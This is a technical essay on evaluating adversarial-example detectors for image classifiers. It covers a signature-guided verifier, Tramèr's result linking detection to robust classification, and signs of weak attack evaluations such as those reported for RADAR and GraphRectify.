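Vashagh and Razavi-Far keep the original classifier and train a copy of it, the verifier, to recover the correct label from attacked images. Each training attack is designed to make the classifier choose a particular wrong class, prevent the verifier from recovering the correct one, and give the classifier's activations a pattern typical of the wrong class. This pattern, called the class's signature, consists of up to 256 activations that best distinguish genuine members of the class from images attacked to look like members.

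The system uses the signatures only during training. If the classifier labels an image "dog" and the verifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.02, the image gets a suspicion score of 0.98. Each class has its own threshold, set so that the system rejects about 5% of clean images.

The table shows the percentage of successful attacks that got past the detector. AA+Refine starts with images from AutoAttack and improves them with a joint PGD attack. C&W has an L2 budget of 3.0, and the others have an L∞ budget of 8/255. STL-10 is a set of photographs in ten classes.

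| Dataset | PGD | Auto-PGD | AA+Refine | C&W, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.2 | 57.5 | 57.1 | 95.6 |
| SVHN | 56.9 | 56.8 | 56.0 | 94.5 |
| STL-10 | 51.3 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 37.6 |

PGD is the only attack that Vashagh and Razavi-Far used in training, so the nearly identical results for the other two L∞ attacks are encouraging. But these attacks aren't very different from PGD, since all three follow gradients under the same norm and AA+Refine ends with PGD.

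Each attack also had to produce an assigned wrong class. An attacker who would accept any wrong class could try all nine and keep an image that passes the detector, which would probably raise the figures.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far also attacked four simpler detectors directly. One uses the classifier's confidence, one uses a score computed from all its logits, and two use its activations. Between 97% and 100% of the L∞ attacks got past them. On CIFAR-10, the confidence detector had an AUC of 0.03, so attacked images were nearly always rated less suspicious than clean ones.

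This comparison mostly shows the value of training against joint attacks, since the verifier had that training and the simpler detectors did not. Without it, 99.8% of attacks on CIFAR-10 also got past the verifier, compared with 53.8% for the full version.

The signatures made detection slightly worse. With them, 57.2% of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 got through, compared with 51.1% without them, and they raised the success rate of every L∞ attack on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They also made the verifier more accurate on clean images, but this does little for the user, who gets the classifier's label, not the verifier's, and the thresholds keep the false-positive rate near 5% either way.

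### Whether the budgets are comparable

The L2 results on CIFAR-10 look like evidence that the verifier can't handle a new norm. But the L2 attacker also had a larger budget. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If an L∞ attacker changes each of them by 8/255, the perturbation's L2 length is

$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74.$$

The L2 budget of 3.0 is about 1.7 times the L2 length of the largest perturbation that the L∞ budget allows, so it permits all of the same perturbations and many others. Even a detector that handled both norms equally well would let more attacks through at 3.0. The 95.6% result means that the verifier offers almost no protection at that budget, but it doesn't show how much of the failure comes from the norm and how much from the larger budget. Repeating the test with an L2 budget of 1.74 or less would help separate the two.

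The same calculation may explain the opposite result on STL-10. Its photographs are 96 by 96 pixels, and at that size an L∞ change of 8/255 can have an L2 length of 5.2, so an L2 budget of 3.0 would exclude many perturbations that the L∞ attacker could use. The system took about four times as long per image on STL-10 as on CIFAR-10, which suggests that it did not shrink the photographs to CIFAR-10's 32 by 32 pixels. If it had, the L2 budget would again have included the whole L∞ budget, and a lower success rate would mean that the L2 attack had failed to find perturbations that existed.

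### What a robust detector would imply

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detection and classification are closely linked, although detection seems easier because the system only has to notice that something is wrong. Anyone who has a detector that is robust up to a distance $\epsilon$ can build a classifier that is robust up to $\epsilon/2$.

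A system with a detector is robust on an image $x$ if it accepts $x$ with the correct label, and if it either rejects or correctly labels every image within $\epsilon$ of $x$. The new classifier uses this system as follows:

1. Given a possibly attacked image $\hat{x}$, it runs the system and returns the label if the system accepts $\hat{x}$.
2. If the system rejects $\hat{x}$, the classifier searches all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the system accepts, and returns that image's label.

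Suppose the attacker moved $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to get $\hat{x}$. The search in step 2 will always find an image, because $x$ lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the system accepts it. Any image the search finds is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$, and therefore within $\epsilon$ of $x$. The system is robust at that distance, so an image it accepts there must have the correct label.

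Error-correcting codes work in the same way. If a sender transmits "cat" as 000 and "dog" as 111, the receiver can detect up to two wrong digits but correct only one. The message 010 is invalid, and the nearest valid message is 000.

Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust up to $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector robust up to $\epsilon$. The detector rejects any image that lies within $\epsilon/2$ of an image the classifier labels differently. It may also reject many clean images, because it accepts only those on which the classifier is robust.

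The new classifier is impractical because searching every image within $\epsilon/2$ is intractable for a deep network. Tramèr argues that it is still informative, because nobody knows how to use unlimited computing time to make classifiers more robust, and there is growing evidence that they are limited by the amount of training data. The construction needs no more data than the detector did. A detection result that implies a classifier far better than any known one therefore deserves as much suspicion as a direct claim to have built that classifier. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors this way, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than the best available.

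The theorem applies to explanation-based detectors too, because the proof doesn't depend on what the detector reads. It also carries over limits on classifiers. On the dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, where a classifier with 99% accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, a detector with the same accuracy on clean images has the same limit at twice the budget. (Tramèr's text gives half the budget here, but the theorem implies twice.)

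We can apply the same check to the newer detectors. The calculation multiplies the classifier's clean accuracy by the share of attacks that fail, then subtracts up to about 5 points for false positives, because the theorem counts a rejected clean image as an error. For the layer-based detector, the table assumes the adversarially trained classifier has 87% clean accuracy, like Madry and colleagues' network. RADAR's figures are for its ResNet-50 version on CIFAR-10, where the success rate of joint attacks at 16/255 rounded to zero.

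| Detector | Budget in its test | Implied robust accuracy of a classifier | At a budget of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature-guided verifier | 8/255 | 34–42% | 4/255 |
| Layer-based, with adversarial training | 8/255 | 76–81% | 4/255 |
| RADAR | 16/255 | 88–93% | 8/255 |

In 2022, the best classifier trained on CIFAR-10 without extra data had about 79% robust accuracy at 4/255. The verifier's result is easy to believe but not much of an improvement, since Madry and colleagues' network classifies 44% of images correctly at 8/255 without rejecting any, though its clean accuracy is lower. The layer-based result would roughly match the 2022 record, so it is possible but needs a stronger test. RADAR's result would imply a classifier that beats the record at twice the budget.

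### What a convincing test reports

A test should attack the detector's own score. Before RADAR's detectors were trained on joint attacks, they had an AUC of 1.00 against ordinary PGD but mostly 0.00 against attacks that also targeted the detector. An evaluator should also run several kinds of joint attack and count an image as broken if any of them succeeds, because a separate average for each attack can hide that they succeed on different images.

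The result should also be reported at a fixed, realistic false-positive rate. The verifier catches 39% of PGD attacks when its threshold rejects 5% of clean CIFAR-10 images, but only 22% when it rejects 1%. *GraphRectify* reports an average AUC of 0.877 under joint attacks and 71% accuracy at a threshold of 0.5. Neither number measures how many attacks would get through if the system rejected only 5% of clean images.

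A false-positive rate also applies only to images like those used to set the threshold. The layer-based detector wrongly rejected 5.6% of new clean images when the target was 5%, but could reject many more when the kind of image changed. Resetting the threshold on clean images of the new kind brought the rate back to between 4.5% and 5.4%.

The test attacks should include some that differ in substance from the training attacks, such as attacks that use another norm or search without gradients. The evaluator should also check that each finished image stays within the perturbation budget. Vashagh and Razavi-Far checked every image they kept and found no violations.

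### Signs that a test has failed

If few attacks get through, the detector may be robust or the attack may be poor. RADAR's results strongly suggest a poor attack. Lapid and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 99.2% with an L∞ budget of 0.01 and 99.8% with a budget of 8/255, about three times as large. The larger budget includes every perturbation that the smaller one allows, so it can't make a competent attacker less successful. Lapid and colleagues explain the higher detection rate by saying that larger perturbations are easier to detect. This may be true of the images that the attack produced, but the attack could have used smaller perturbations.

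The RADAR paper reports that after training, the attacker's loss levelled off within a few iterations at a much higher value than before, and interprets this as a sign of robustness. Gradient masking or a poorly chosen step size could produce the same curve. The attacks used a fixed step of 0.03 with a budget of 0.063, so two steps could move an image almost to the limit. Auto-PGD would be a better test of whether the loss can go lower.

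The verifier's results are another reason to doubt RADAR's. Both methods train a second network on joint attacks, but more than half of the attacks got past the verifier, while almost none got past RADAR at twice the budget. RADAR could be better because the two networks learn different tasks, but an independent attack is needed to confirm a difference this large.

In *GraphRectify*, one step of FGSM lowered the detector's AUC to 0.836, 20 steps of PGD lowered it to 0.874, and a 100-step attack modelled on Auto-PGD lowered it only to 0.912. Longer attacks should normally do better, so this order is suspicious. It is not conclusive, because the AUC measures only evasion of the detector, and the longer attacks may have evaded it less but fooled the classifier more often. Measuring how often each attack did both, at a fixed false-positive rate, would show which was stronger.

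A gradient-free attack can reveal gradient masking only if it targets the part whose gradients are in doubt. *A Few Large Shifts* reports a 1,000-query test with SimBA, which changes the image by trial and error. SimBA reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to 5.5%, while the system with the detector had a robust accuracy of 97.6%. But the attack had access only to the classifier's output, not the detector's score, so it was a zero-knowledge attack and couldn't show whether the detector's gradients were misleading.

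A last check on a joint attack is to remove the limit on how much it can change an image. The attacker can then replace a photograph of a cat with an unaltered photograph of a dog. A detector with a 5% false-positive rate accepts about 95% of such photographs, and the classifier will correctly label most of them as dogs. If the joint attack succeeds much less often than that, its failures are weak evidence that the detector is robust.
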